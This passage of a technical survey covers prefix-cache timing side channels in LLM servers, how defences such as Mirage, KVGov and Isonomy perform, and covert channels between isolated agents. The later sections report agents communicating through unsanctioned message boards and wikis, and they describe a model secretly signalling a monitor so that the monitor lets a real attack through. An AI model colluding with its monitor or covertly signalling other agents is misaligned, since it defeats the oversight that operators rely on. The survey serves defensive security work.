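For example, an attacker could use one account to cache a three-block text. If the victim then sends the same text, the flag goes on the third block. If the victim sends only the first block and continues differently, the flag goes on the first. A probe from the attacker's second account reuses everything up to the flag, which is three blocks in the first case and one in the second. Sun and Xiao read such flags with an advantage of 0.97 from the probe's own response and 0.98 from the listeners.

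Their other paper, *Isonomy*, reports a result that appears to contradict this finding but is compatible with it. When they tested their own version of CacheSolidarity, the attacker identified the right prompt among eight in only 12% to 13% of trials, which is no better than chance. In that test, ordinary users had already shared a 512-token template, so the system stopped the attacker's probes at the end of the template, before the text the attacker was testing. CacheSolidarity protects what follows an opening that several users have already shared, but it does not hide a text's first reuse by another account or the position of the flags.

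CacheSolidarity can also turn its protection off when cache hits and misses take about equally long, which happens on busy servers. This saves computation and is safe against an attacker who watches only the probe. But Sun and Xiao's listeners still worked on a half-loaded server, so CacheSolidarity might turn protection off while an attack is still possible. Sun and Xiao could not test this feature because the public code did not include it, so they ran the system with protection always on.

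Another way to limit sharing comes from cloud storage, where providers save space by keeping one copy of identical files. The system shares a text only after the number of accounts that have sent it reaches a secret threshold, chosen at random for each text. With 20 possible thresholds, a single probe has an advantage of only about 0.05. But Sun and Xiao point out that an attacker with 20 accounts can make the text shareable by sending it from all of them. If the attacker also knows when the victim will send a request, they can then queue listeners behind it to learn whether it contained the text.

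## Sharing a cache while hiding its hits

Separate caches stop customers from testing for each other's text, but the server then has to compute shared text again for each customer. A provider could avoid this repeated work by keeping one cache for everyone and hiding the hits. The simplest way is to hold back the answer to each hit until a miss would have finished. A provider could also delay every answer by a random amount, or release all answers on a schedule that does not depend on hits.

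A cache hit also shortens the wait for requests queued behind it. Listeners can detect this, so a defence that disguises hits has to hide it too. The timing defences in KVGov (August 2026) and Mirage (November 2026) cover only the responses to the attacker's own guesses. Isonomy, also from November, is meant for services where listeners cannot detect other users' work.

### Making a hit look like a miss

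After auditing commercial services, Gu and colleagues suggested delaying responses when a prompt hits the cache. They noted that the provider would still benefit, because a cached prompt takes less GPU time even if the customer has to wait for the answer.

Choosing the delay is difficult because the provider has to estimate how long a computation that never ran would have taken. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao applied several rules to response times recorded on an unprotected server. Three rules delayed only the hits, and none brought the upper bound on a probe's advantage below 0.124. At some settings, a delayed hit came back later than a real miss, which also reveals the hit. Rules that delayed every request lowered the bound to 0.10 but added between 0.83 and about 2 seconds to the average request.

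Delaying the probe's answer so that it looks exactly like a miss would not stop listeners. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao report that listeners still had an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 in this case on idle vLLM and SGLang servers.

*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) is designed to spare most customers the delay by adding it only after signs of an attack. To recover an unknown text, an attacker has to try many continuations of the same opening, which ordinary users seldom do. Mirage therefore keeps a score for each user on each sensitive opening. A new continuation adds 1 to the score, an exact repeat adds nothing, and the score shrinks by 0.5% every second. Mirage answers the first continuation at full speed. A second one soon afterwards raises the score to almost 2, and Mirage then delays every answer to that user under that opening until the score falls to 1. Falling from 2 to 1 takes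 about 138 seconds if the user tries no new continuations.

To choose the delay, Mirage fits a line to the times of recent requests that missed the cache:

time to first token ≈ a + b × L

Here L is the prompt's length in tokens, a is the fixed overhead and b is the time per token. Mirage adds enough to cover about 97% of real misses, plus a margin of 20%. It applies this minimum to both hits and misses, so nearly all of them return at the minimum time. It also delays the rest of the answer by the same amount, because otherwise the tokens held up behind the first one would arrive in a burst. If several delayed answers are waiting for prompts with the same opening, Mirage releases them in random order, which defeats attacks such as PromptPeek that rely on the order of answers.

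The threat model assumes the attacker is an ordinary customer, possibly with several accounts, who can empty the cache and time every token. The threat model doesn't cover token counts, so a provider would also have to hide the number of cached tokens and the discount for them. Yan and Zhang tested Mirage on SGLang against three published attacks, with the server handling one request at a time to make the timing as clear as possible. The table shows each attack's success rate without and with Mirage, measured as a share of sensitive tokens for OptiLeak and as a share of 500 prompts for the other two.

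| Model | Early Bird | InputSnatch | OptiLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 1.8 billion parameters | 6.2% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 67.6% → 0.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 33.4% → 0.0% | 34.2% → 0.4% | 81.8% → 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14 billion | 92.4% → 0.2% | 59.4% → 0.4% | 68.8% → 0.0% |

Timing still revealed a little about which requests hit the cache. When Yan and Zhang trained classifiers on the timing of whole answers from the largest model, the probability that a classifier ranked a random hit above a random miss fell from 0.98 to 0.60, where guessing would give 0.5.

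Mirage added little delay for ordinary users. A first visit to a sensitive opening took 150 ms, versus 149 ms without it, and the wait rose to 418 ms only during an attack. When 64 customers shared one sensitive opening on a nearly full server, the time to first token was 542 ms without a defence, 611 ms with Mirage and 1,858 ms with separate caches. Mirage was much faster than separate caches because the GPU still skipped the cached work.

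Mirage's main weakness is that it does not delay an account's first probe of a text, which, as with CacheSolidarity, is enough to check whether a known document is in the cache. Sun and Xiao applied Mirage's rule to their own recordings and could not detect the delayed hits. However, an account's first probe of a 7,168-token text had an advantage of 0.24, and an attacker with several accounts gets one such probe from each. Delaying first visits as well would close this gap, but it would have added 1.60 seconds to the average request in their recordings.

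Counting all users' continuations together would also stop an attacker from using several accounts. But then many honest users of the same document look like an attacker. In a test of this setting, Mirage delayed 93% of legitimate requests, which took 87 ms instead of 25 ms.

A patient attacker could wait for the score to decay between guesses. Yan and Zhang reached a success rate of 76.5% this way, but only by resetting the score before each guess, keeping the victim's text in the cache throughout and removing traces of the attacker's own probes. They argue that on a real server, other traffic would push the victim's text out of the cache during the long waits. That argument is weaker for services that now promise to keep cached text for 30 minutes or more.

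Yan and Zhang also adapted Mirage to semantic caches, where it counts how many different subjects a user asks about in quick succession. In trials where an attacker tried to tell which of ten medical topics someone had asked about, Mirage cut the success rate from 96–99% to 4–13%, about the same as guessing.

Mirage probably does not stop listeners, because it delays and reorders only answers to prompts whose opening is already under suspicion, and listeners can begin their prompts with unrelated text. Yan and Zhang consider it an advantage that the GPU keeps serving other requests at full speed during the delay, but this also lets listeners detect the saved time. Neither Yan and Zhang nor Sun and Xiao tested Mirage against listeners.

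### Delaying every answer at random

A random delay on every answer would affect listeners too. Addagada's KVGov includes such a delay as one of several components, though its main protection is a secret salt for each customer. In its threat model, attackers can time their own requests to the millisecond. That would include listeners, but the evaluation covers only the guesses themselves.

Addagada simulated 1,000 trials of two attacks with each component switched on by itself.

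| Protection | PromptPeek succeeds | InputSnatch succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| A salt for each customer | 0% | 0% |
| Keeping prompts with personal data out of the cache | 100% | 90.5% |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 20 ms | 0.3% | 100% |
| Emptying the cache after each session | 19.5% | 9.8% |

As Addagada points out, the results for no protection and for salts follow from how the simulation works and are not experimental findings. The noise result is also weak evidence. In the simulation, a hit took 5 ms and a miss 50 ms, and the PromptPeek attacker succeeded only if a list of response times had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the victim's. Noise can push the correlation below 0.85 without hiding the hits. With a gap of 45 ms and noise of 20 ms, an attacker who looks at one answer still has an advantage of 0.74. Moreover, the real PromptPeek uses the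 order of answers rather than a correlation between times. The simulated InputSnatch attacker learned directly whether a text was in the cache, so noise could not affect the outcome.

KVGov takes only about 1.3 microseconds per request to create a salt, so its main drawback is the lost cache reuse between customers. Starting the salt after a shared template would recover most of that reuse. For a 2,000-token template followed by 119 private tokens, it would keep an estimated 93% of the time saved by full sharing, based on extrapolation from measured response times. vLLM would need a new setting to start the salt there.

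KVGov also decides which customers to audit for suspicious probing. It concentrates audits on those with the most valuable data, distributing them so that an attacker would expect the same gain from any audited customer. In one simulated set of customers, this reduced the attacker's expected gain by 12.6% compared with random audits. Like SafeKV's monitor, these audits happen only after a probe has returned its result.

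Twenty milliseconds is far too little noise to stop listeners. A cache hit can move every listener behind it by a full step of about 156 ms, and an attacker can average several listeners to cancel out the noise. Sun and Xiao calculated how well this works. The attacker places one group of listeners in the step before the probe's and an equal group in the step after it, then compares the two groups' average arrival times. If every answer gets an independent, normally distributed delay, then

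advantage ≥ 2Φ( s / (2√(σₑ² + 2σ²/k)) ) − 1

The symbols have the following meanings:

- s is the shift, the extra time by which the later group trails the earlier one if the probe misses;
- σ is the standard deviation of the delay added to each answer;
- σₑ is the standard deviation of the engine's own variation over the two steps;
- k is the number of listeners in each group;
- Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

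Averaging k answers divides the variance of the added noise by k, and taking the difference between two such averages doubles it, giving the term 2σ²/k. The attacker's best cut-off is halfway between the expected results for a hit and a miss, so the formula contains half the shift.

With a shift of 156 ms, noise of 20 ms, one listener in each group and negligible engine noise, the square root is √(2 × 20²) = 28.3 ms. Since 156 / (2 × 28.3) = 2.76 and Φ(2.76) is about 0.997, the advantage is at least 0.994.

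Lowering the bound to 0.1 against eight listeners in each group requires a σ of about eight times the shift, or 1.2 seconds in this example. Since a delay cannot be negative, a normal distribution with that spread would mean an average wait of several seconds. Exponential delays, which are mostly short with a few very long ones, require an even longer average wait. The earliest answer in each group usually has almost no delay, so the attacker can compare those two answers. The average delay must then be 38 times the shift, or 5.9 seconds.

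Tests on recordings from an idle vLLM server gave similar results. Against an attacker who averaged the listeners, exponential delays had to average 9 to 16 times the shift to reduce the advantage to 0.1. This added 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per answer, depending on the length of the cached text and how the attacker arranged the listeners. With KVGov's 20 ms of noise, the advantage stayed at 0.986 or more for texts of at least 1,024 tokens. It fell to 0.67 only for a 256-token text that shifted the listeners by 10 ms.

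Sun and Xiao also considered holding each answer until the end of a fixed time slot. An attacker who knows when the engine's steps end can time a listener so that a miss pushes it just past the end of a slot, so its answer arrives a whole slot later. Their formula assumes the delays are independent. They leave open whether some forms of shared delay, such as holding back all customers' answers by the same amount, could work better.

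### Why a visible benefit is also a signal

These failures have a common cause. When a customer gets faster answers because other people have already sent the same text, the customer can measure the speedup, and so can an attacker who sends the same requests. The provider cannot limit the speedup to honest customers, because an attacker can open an ordinary account.

Sun and Xiao turned this into a theorem. Let ε be the largest advantage that any customer within the rate limits can get in telling whether one other account has sent a particular text. ε covers everything the customer can observe, including listeners. Now suppose that k other accounts have the text. If R is the range of whatever the customer cares about, such as a waiting time between zero and a maximum, then

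average gain from the shared text ≤ R × k × ε

The proof treats the customer who benefits as the observer. It starts with all k accounts holding the text and replaces it with fresh text in one account at a time. By the definition of ε, each replacement changes the probabilities of what the customer sees by at most ε. After k replacements, no other account holds the text, so the customer no longer benefits, and the probabilities have changed by at most kε in total.

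If waits range up to two seconds, five other accounts hold a text and ε is 0.01, sharing can reduce the average wait by at most 2 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.1 seconds. If ε is zero, only the provider can benefit from sharing. The theorem holds no matter how the provider uses customers' identities, but it assumes that the accounts holding the text do not reveal it in another way, such as through the length of their answers. Sun and Xiao leave open whether a provider could pass the benefit only to very large customers, whose traffic exceeds the limits assumed for an attacker.

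### Releasing answers on a schedule

A provider that wants to keep the whole benefit of sharing a cache could release every answer at a time that doesn't depend on cache hits. Predictive mitigation, a technique from 2010, predicts each release time from information the attacker already has and slows the schedule after a wrong prediction. Sun and Xiao applied it to their recordings with a predictor that knew exactly how the attack worked. On an idle server, it guaranteed that the attacker's advantage stayed below 0.1 for texts of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, and answers came 10 to 12 ms later than with account salts. With other users' traffic on the server, the guarantee held in only two of eight cases, and answers came more than half a second later than with salts.

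Another option is to release the results of each step at a fixed deadline. Sun and Xiao tested this with the matrix multiplications of an 8-billion-parameter model and found that the GPU's behaviour could still reveal hits. The GPU is briefly idle after a hit, which makes it run faster in the next few steps, so it misses fewer deadlines. With no safety margin, the advantage was 0.98. A margin of 2% reduced it to 0.55, and at 5% the hits were undetectable. But when they repeated the test with a new calibration, they measured advantages between 0.19 and 0.57 at margins of 3%, 5% and 7%. The timer that released the results ran late by an amount that varied by about 10 microseconds, depending on how long the GPU had been idle.

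Sun and Xiao prove that a provider can, in principle, hide cache hits exactly on one instance. The provider runs a simulated copy of the scheduler next to the real engine. The copy handles the same requests but treats every hit on another account's text as a miss, and each of its steps lasts a fixed time chosen in advance. The real engine runs the same batches but skips the cached work, then waits for the simulated step to end. Everything customers can see, including the reported token counts and the bill, follows the simulated copy.

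In the earlier example of a probe with four cached tokens and five listeners behind it, the GPU would be idle during the first step. The listeners' answers would still leave in steps 2 to 4, as they would after a miss. Nobody can tell the two cases apart, because the simulated copy never uses the information that differs between them.

The proof assumes that every real step finishes within the fixed time, that the release timers are exact, and that each answer depends only on its own request, which requires batch-invariant kernels. It also assumes that the accounts that hold the text do not reveal it through their own behaviour. The provider gains only idle GPU time, which saves energy but does not let the server handle more customers. Sun and Xiao have not proved that the method works with several instances.

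It also adds delays during operation. The provider never executes the skipped work, so it cannot know exactly how long that work would have taken. Two GPUs could behave identically except that this work would take slightly longer on one of them. A provider that always skips the work cannot tell which GPU it has. A miss would finish later on the slower GPU, so a hit must wait for the slower time to look like a miss in either case. The same applies to every new kind of step that might contain a hit, whether or not it does. On a server with full steps and no pauses, these delays accumulate.

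On the L40S GPU, a hit on 1,024 tokens saves 68 ms once. If the provider knows step durations to within 0.13%, each full step of 156 ms needs about 0.2 ms of padding. After roughly 335 steps, or 52 seconds, the padding has taken as much time as the hit saved. With 16% uncertainty, it does so in less than half a second. More frequent hits would save more GPU time, but customers still could not benefit from it, and the padding slows everyone down.

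A provider could avoid the padding by replacing the skipped work with other work of exactly the same shape. Usually that means computing the cached text again, so the hit saves nothing.

### Isonomy's hidden hits

Isonomy provides a weaker guarantee but recovers most of the throughput. Sun and Xiao designed it to defend against attackers who can send any request and see their own tokens and usage counts, even from inside the victim's account. It does not hide the effect of a hit on other requests, so operators are supposed to use it only where a load-visibility test detects no such effect.

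For each request, Isonomy works out what would have happened if the request's hidden hits, those on text from outside its sharing group, had been misses. Sun and Xiao call this imaginary request the miss twin. In the prediction mode, Isonomy reconstructs the twin's place in the queue and the steps it would have taken, and adds up the estimated durations of those steps. It then adds a random margin and releases the first token at the resulting time, or when the token is ready if that is later.

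Suppose the twin's predicted time is 900 ms and the margin is 20 ms. A hit ready after 500 ms and a miss ready after 905 ms both wait until 920 ms, but a miss that takes 935 ms is sent at 935 ms. Hits are almost never that late, so a very late answer reveals a miss. Isonomy chooses its margins from recent prediction errors so that such cases should give the attacker an advantage of only 0.01. A fixed margin could give the same protection, but Isonomy's random margin holds requests for 12% to 17% less time.

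With several instances, Isonomy also has to hide where a request ran, because cache-aware routing may send a hit to a busier instance than a miss. It therefore times the twin on the instance that the gateway would have chosen without knowing about the hidden text. Sun and Xiao compared this rule with one that timed the twin on the instance where the request actually ran. When they sent probes just as a second, nearly idle instance came back into service, the upper bound on a probe's advantage was 0.433 with the alternative rule and 0.074, which is within measurement noise, with Isonomy's.

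In the execution mode, Isonomy runs steps of the same shape as the twin's instead of predicting how long they take. In each step, it reserves the space that the cached tokens would have taken and fills it with tokens from another waiting request, or with dummy tokens if no suitable request is waiting. The request that hit the cache gets its first token when the twin would have, and the time saved goes to the requests that filled the gap.

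The next table gives the upper bound on a single probe's advantage for a 7,168-token text, and the throughput on two instances as a fraction of the throughput with full sharing.

| Configuration | Advantage, 2 instances | Advantage, 4 instances | Advantage, 8 instances | Throughput, mostly conversations | Throughput, more shared documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | 0.249 | 0.216 | 0.186 | 1 | 1 |
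| Prediction mode | 0.021 | 0.045 | 0.019 | 0.984 | 0.977 |
| Execution mode | 0.021 | 0.051 | 0.027 | 0.477 | 0.512 |

All the bounds for Isonomy are within measurement noise. An attacker in the victim's own account who had to pick the right prompt out of eight succeeded in 11% to 12% of trials, no better than guessing. The prediction mode also had higher throughput than account salts, which kept 0.945 and 0.802 on the same workloads.

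The execution mode lost about half of the throughput because there was often no suitable request, so it computed dummy tokens instead. When requests in the same conversation shared their hits openly, few hits needed hiding and throughput matched that of full sharing.

The prediction mode makes customers wait longer. On the workload of mostly conversations, it delayed hits by 340 ms on average and misses by 19 ms. On a lightly loaded server, it added 0.22 to 0.46 seconds to the time within which 90% of requests got their first token, so it could not meet a half-second target. Customers also pay full price for text whose cache hit is hidden, because a discount would reveal the hit.

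The figure of 0.98 may not hold on much larger services, where more text repeats and there are more hits to hide. In simulations scaled up to represent 4,096 instances, the prediction mode kept 85% to 86% of the throughput of full sharing. Mixture-of-experts models need extra care because how long a step takes depends on the text. On one such model, the original execution mode gave an attacker an advantage of 0.68 to 0.80 in detecting hits. After Sun and Xiao changed both modes to account for the text, the leak fell to within measurement noise.

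Leakage too small to measure with one probe could still add up over many. Sun and Xiao estimate that if hits still came back 20 ms early on average, an attacker would need 218 to 1,417 independent probes for an advantage of 0.5. Their data do not rule out other patterns of leakage for which as few as six probes would be enough. But the attacker can seldom repeat a probe, because the first one puts the text in the cache. When Sun and Xiao sent eight probes almost at once, an average of at most two or three were the first to reach an instance, and only those could still reveal anything.

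Isonomy can keep 98% of the throughput without contradicting the theorem that perfect hiding leaves customers no benefit, because its hiding is not perfect in the theorem's sense. The theorem covers everything a customer can observe on any server, including an idle one. Isonomy's customers benefit because the skipped work shortens everyone's queue. Its prediction mode does not hide this saving, and relies on the service being large enough that no customer can trace it to a particular hit.

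A small leak can also allow a large benefit when many accounts share a text. If ε were 0.02 with listeners included, and 50 other accounts held the text, kε would be 1 and the theorem would set no limit on the gain. Many hits together can noticeably speed up a busy service even though each one is almost impossible to detect.

Isonomy's protection therefore depends on the service that uses it. The load-visibility tests do not rule out a modest leak at OpenAI and Gemini. On a single vLLM instance, the prediction mode would hide a hit from the customer who sent the probe but not from that customer's listeners. An operator who needs isolation on such a server has to separate the caches with salts and give up reuse between them.

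## Whether isolated agents could signal to each other through the server

Two AI agents that are supposed to be isolated might cooperate to exchange information, whereas the victims of the attacks described so far wanted to keep their text private. An operator may separate agents so that one with access to confidential files can't pass anything to one with access to the internet. The operator may also want to stop a model from colluding with a monitor, a second model that checks its actions. If either pair shares a model server, the server's cache, queue and batches are possible covert channels.

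### The confinement problem

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The program needs the data to do its job, but the customer doesn't want it to pass any to the program's owner. Access controls can keep the program away from other files, but they can't stop it from leaking the data it was given. A leak is also harder to notice than a wrong answer, because it usually leaves the customer no evidence.

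Lampson listed six ways for the data to escape and sorted them into three kinds:

- **Storage** that the program can write and its owner can read, such as a file, or the lock that shows whether a file is in use.
- **Legitimate channels**, such as the bill, because the owner has to receive a copy and the program can influence the amount.
- **Covert channels**, which nobody intended for communication, such as the program's effect on the speed of the whole computer.

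The term "covert channel" now usually includes the storage kind too. A model server has all three of Lampson's kinds of channel. A prefix cache is storage that one agent can write to and another can test, the discount for cached tokens reveals the same information on the bill, and a long prompt slows down other requests in the queue. Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory between calls, but a prefix cache is designed to keep data between requests.

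The simplest rule would forbid a confined program from calling any other program, but Lampson considered this impractical because every program relies on the operating system. He proposed instead that the customer decide everything the program puts into each channel. For example, the customer could work out the bill in advance from a published price list, and the operating system could slow the program down to match an agreed pattern. He admitted that this might be burdensome. A customer willing to accept some leakage could choose the easier option of limiting how much information each channel can carry.

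Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing the timing channels would be impractical. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he reasoned that each program would have to see a virtual time that depended only on its own activity, and that its users would still have clocks outside the system. Sun and Xiao's simulated scheduler is a modern version of the virtual-time idea. It releases answers at times that don't depend on cache hits, and its delays also build up on a busy server.

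### From noninterference to bits per second

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced noninterference and defined it by a test. Take any sequence w of commands from all users, delete those of group A, and compare what group B sees:

what B sees after w = what B sees after w without A's commands

This must hold for every possible w. Suppose agent A sends a long prompt and agent B then sends a short one. If B's answer would have arrived a step sooner without A's prompt, A has interfered with B. The original definition covers only the outputs in the mathematical model of the system, so it counts this delay as interference only if the model includes the time of each answer.

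Sun and Xiao's version of noninterference, described at the start, compares two texts of equal length. This is suitable when a victim's secret is the text itself, but it doesn't rule out signalling, because a cooperating agent can also vary the length, number and timing of its requests. A server could therefore hide every customer's cached text and still let two agents communicate.

Operators often want agents to influence each other, but only by an approved route. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives the example of an encryption device in which messages may pass from the private side to the network, but their contents must go through the encryption unit. The basic definition of noninterference can't express this rule, because the private side does affect the network. Building on work by Haigh and Young, Rushby showed how to allow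 influence only when an approved component has acted in between. A similar policy could let one agent send another a report only after a reviewer had approved it.

A system either satisfies noninterference or it doesn't, and a busy shared server doesn't. The US Department of Defense's evaluation criteria of the 1980s, known as the Orange Book, therefore had developers estimate how many bits per second a covert channel could carry. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* sets three levels:

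| Capacity of the channel | Guidance |
|---|---|
| more than 100 bits per second | high; a system that leaks this fast should not be called secure |
| less than 1 bit per second | acceptable in most settings |
| more than 1 bit in 10 seconds | administrators should be able to audit its use, where possible |

The limit of 100 bits per second was about the speed of many computer terminals at the time. Han and Talbot sent 44 million bits per second between programs on one GPU, which is 440,000 times the limit. But a fixed limit is a poor measure of the damage a leak could do, because secrets vary so much in size. At the "acceptable" rate of one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key takes a little over four minutes to send, while a gigabyte of model weights takes about 250 years.

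### Why a cooperating sender makes signalling easier

A side-channel attacker has to discover what a victim wrote, usually by testing many wrong guesses. Two cooperating agents can agree on the possible messages beforehand, so the receiver doesn't have to guess. False alarms also matter far less when the receiver is distinguishing between two equally likely signals than when an attacker is searching a long list of candidates.

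Like the colluding program in the experiment on neighbouring GPUs, the sender can choose a strong, regular signal and repeat any signal the receiver might have missed. Lampson pointed out that suitable coding can get a message through however small the program's effect on the system, as long as it isn't zero. A smaller effect only makes the channel slower.

Some defences against guessing prompts therefore do little to stop cooperating agents from signalling to each other. Mirage and CacheSolidarity make it much harder to recover an unknown prompt, but neither reliably hides the result of a first probe, and a cooperating pair may need only that result.

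Even cooperating agents usually can't choose which instance handles their requests, and other customers' traffic adds noise. They also need to agree on what a signal means, which is difficult if they have never been able to communicate. A person could give both agents the same instructions, or the agents might arrive at the same convention independently. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) cites studies in which language models settled on the same obvious choices in coordination games. Preliminary results suggest that the models' success depends on shared material, repeated contact and common knowledge.

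### What agents have done so far

Two demonstrations in late 2026 tested whether models can signal to each other when people ask them to. In November, Deshpande and Africa showed that sandboxed models sharing an inference server could exchange information. Tom's Hardware's *Sandboxed AI models secretly talk via GPU rounding errors* reports that they called the set-up contrived, told the models the protocol in advance and saw accuracy fall under realistic traffic. OpenAI had reported in October that agents in separate virtual machines exchanged test secrets when asked to communicate. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) reports that in most of its tests the company had pointed the agents to a channel or given them a protocol.

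Agents have also communicated without permission by much easier routes than side channels. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated had used an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI reported that agents had communicated through a shared package manager. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, described other agents that exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks.

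In the demonstrations, people set the goal and mostly supplied the method, so the results show what models can do with help, not that a model would look for such a channel by itself. The incidents show that agents will use an unapproved route without being asked, at least when it helps with their task and takes little effort. In the publicly known cases of unprompted signalling, agents used services that could store ordinary text, not the cache, queue or arithmetic of a model server.

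An operator therefore has more reason to start with shared services that agents can write to. A wiki page can hold a full explanation, including instructions for agents that have never communicated before, while a timing channel carries a bit or less at a time. Agents might turn to harder routes once the easy ones were closed, but neither the demonstrations nor the incidents show whether they would.

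### What each channel requires

A channel works only if both agents share the component it uses and the receiver can observe the sender's effect on that component. The table lists the mechanisms from earlier sections and the setting that removes each one. In the table, "separate engine" means a separate instance of the engine.

| Mechanism | What the sessions must share | What the receiver must observe | Setting that removes it |
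|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse of cached prompts | a cache and a cache salt | a clock, the cached-token count or the bill | a separate salt for each agent |
| Competition for cache space | an engine's memory | a clock, the cached-token count or the bill | a separate engine |
| Reuse of answers in a semantic cache | the stored answers | the text of an answer, or a clock | a separate store for each agent |
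| Delays in the queue or batch | an engine | a clock | a separate engine |
| Changes in the order of addition | an engine | log-probabilities or other small numerical differences | batch-invariant kernels |
| One quantization scale for a batch | a batch | log-probabilities | per-token or static scales |
| Experts that run out of room | a batch | log-probabilities or a changed answer | no limit on tokens per expert |
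| Data left in GPU local memory | a GPU | the memory, through its own GPU code | clearing the memory between programs |
| Competition between GPU programs | a GPU or other hardware in one machine | delays, through its own GPU code and a clock | no agent code on shared machines |

Salts protect a victim's text better than they prevent agents from signaling to each other. They stop one agent from reusing another's cached prompts, but both agents still store their data in the same memory. One agent's long prompts can push out the other's entries, which then have to be computed again. A guaranteed minimum storage time, such as OpenAI and Anthropic now offer, should prevent this until that time runs out.

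Isonomy was also built for a different purpose. Sun and Xiao hide whether a request hit the cache, and they point out that any rate limit that discounts cached tokens must treat a hidden hit as a miss. But they don't try to hide that a request is running, so a sender could still signal through the load it puts on the server. They also exclude numerical differences in the output from the design's scope.

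Running a separate engine for each trust domain removes the first seven channels, provided the engines don't share a store of KV data or answers, but it loses the savings from running many customers' requests together. An operator who can't afford this for every agent could start by giving the monitors separate engines. Tom's Hardware reports that Deshpande and Africa recommend running a monitor on a different engine from the model it checks, as well as using batch-invariant kernels and separate caches.

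### Text-only models and agents with tools

A model that only reads and writes text can observe very little of this. It receives tokens without their arrival times, and it receives its bill or log-probabilities only if other software adds them to the prompt. It can't send a test request or run code on the GPU. It can still act as a sender by writing a longer answer, which occupies the batch for more steps.

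Two channels in the table need extra care even for such a model. A semantic cache can return an answer that another agent caused the server to store, and the model needs only text to read it. Rounding differences arise inside the model's own computation, so taking away its clock doesn't remove them. They are hard to use because they seldom change a word of the answer, but only batch-invariant kernels or a separate engine removes them.

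An agent with tools may be able to do much more. If it can run code and send requests to a model API, it can observe everything an ordinary customer can. If it can also start programs on a shared GPU, it could use the last two channels in the table. An operator therefore mainly needs to know what an agent's tools let it observe, which can differ between agents that run the same model.

Operators can limit what an agent observes about the server by sending its requests through a gateway that removes cached-token counts and log-probabilities. Blocking the agent's access to a clock is less reliable, because a program can estimate time by counting its own operations.

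*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents that includes such controls. Its threat model covers signals sent through the frequency of calls, the size of outputs, timing and the presence or absence of an interface. The system gives each agent fixed slices of processor time, and a gateway pads outgoing messages and controls their pace. The researchers describe the gateway's controls as reducing the capacity of covert channels, which is a weaker aim than removing them. The system's controls apply only to the agent's environment and messages, so the model server would still need the settings in the table.

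### How much one reading carries

An advantage can be converted into bits. Suppose the receiver makes one yes-or-no reading and is equally likely to be wrong in either direction. If the probability of an error is p, the receiver says "yes" with probability 1 − p when the answer is yes and p when it is no. The advantage a is the difference, 1 − 2p, so

p = (1 − a) / 2

The capacity of one reading, which is the most information it can carry on average, is then

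capacity = 1 − H((1 − a) / 2) bits

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the uncertainty that the errors leave. With no errors, H is 0 and the reading carries one full bit. If the receiver is only guessing, H is 1 and the reading carries nothing.

The table applies the formula to four of Sun and Xiao's results. The first three are measurements of how well an observer could detect a cached text, and the last is an upper bound on how well an observer could detect a long prompt.

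| Setting | Advantage | Chance of error | Capacity of one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vLLM instance, up to half load | 0.98 | 1% | 0.92 bit |
| Four instances with cache-aware routing, 1,024-token text, half load | 0.60 | 20% | 0.28 bit |
| Four instances used in turn, same text and load | 0.11 | 44.5% | 0.009 bit |
| OpenAI's API, one listener | at most 0.037 | at least 48.15% | 0.001 bit |

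With ideal coding, a long message would need about 1.1 readings per bit at an advantage of 0.98 and about 1,000 at an advantage of 0.037. Coding works best over long messages. If the agents sent a single bit by repeating it, the receiver would need about 4,000 readings at the lower advantage to be right 99% of the time, and one reading at the higher advantage.

A bandwidth estimate also depends on how long each reading takes. At one reading every five seconds, the first channel would carry 0.18 bits per second, which would be acceptable in most settings but worth auditing under the Orange Book's guidelines. The last would carry one bit every 84 minutes.

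The figure of 0.001 bit applies only to the statistic Sun and Xiao tested, the time to first token of a single later request. Their test used one long prompt at a time, but a cooperating sender could submit many at once. The highest bound for a whole burst of listeners, 0.148 on Gemini, corresponds to 0.016 bit per reading.

The amount of information per reading also depends on the assumption of equal errors. Suppose a long prompt unmistakably delayed 3.7% of listeners and did not delay the others, and nothing else caused such a delay. The advantage would still be 0.037, but a reading could carry about 0.02 bit, 20 times as much as with equal errors, because the receiver could trust every delay it saw. A large service might produce this pattern if the two agents' requests only occasionally reached the same instance.

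The timing bound also doesn't cover channels that don't depend on timing. If two agents share a cache and can both read the cached-token count, one reading can carry nearly a full bit, even on a service where listeners detect nothing from timing. Agents in the same Anthropic workspace, for example, meet both conditions unless the operator hides the count.

### When a single bit matters

A channel's low capacity is good protection for a secret that needs many bits, such as a long document or a model's weights, but much weaker protection for the answer to an important yes-or-no question. In an example from Deshpande's discussion, reported by Tom's Hardware, a model could tell a colluding monitor that an apparent attack is not a test. The monitor could then let the real attack through and keep its record looking good by reporting the tests.

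Schroeder de Witt argues that limiting the flow of information between strategic agents need not limit what they can achieve together. A limit on leakage restricts how many bits get out, but not which ones. An ordinary program has no particular reason to choose the most damaging fact in a customer's file, but an agent that can reason may recognise that fact and expect its partner to recognise it too. If both agents know which question the signal answers, the channel only has to carry the answer.

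Suppose an agent handles a long medical record and can send one bit to another agent. If both agents understand the bit to mean "this person has the diagnosis", sending it may cause most of the harm that leaking the full record could, whereas a random bit from the file would reveal almost nothing. The same applies to a bit that indicates whether someone is likely to default on a loan or belongs to a protected group.

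One could object that this is only data compression, since the agents' shared knowledge works like a codebook. Schroeder de Witt accepts the comparison and agrees that the classical limits on information remain correct. The argument concerns what people infer from them. A small leak implies limited harm only if at least one of three conditions holds:

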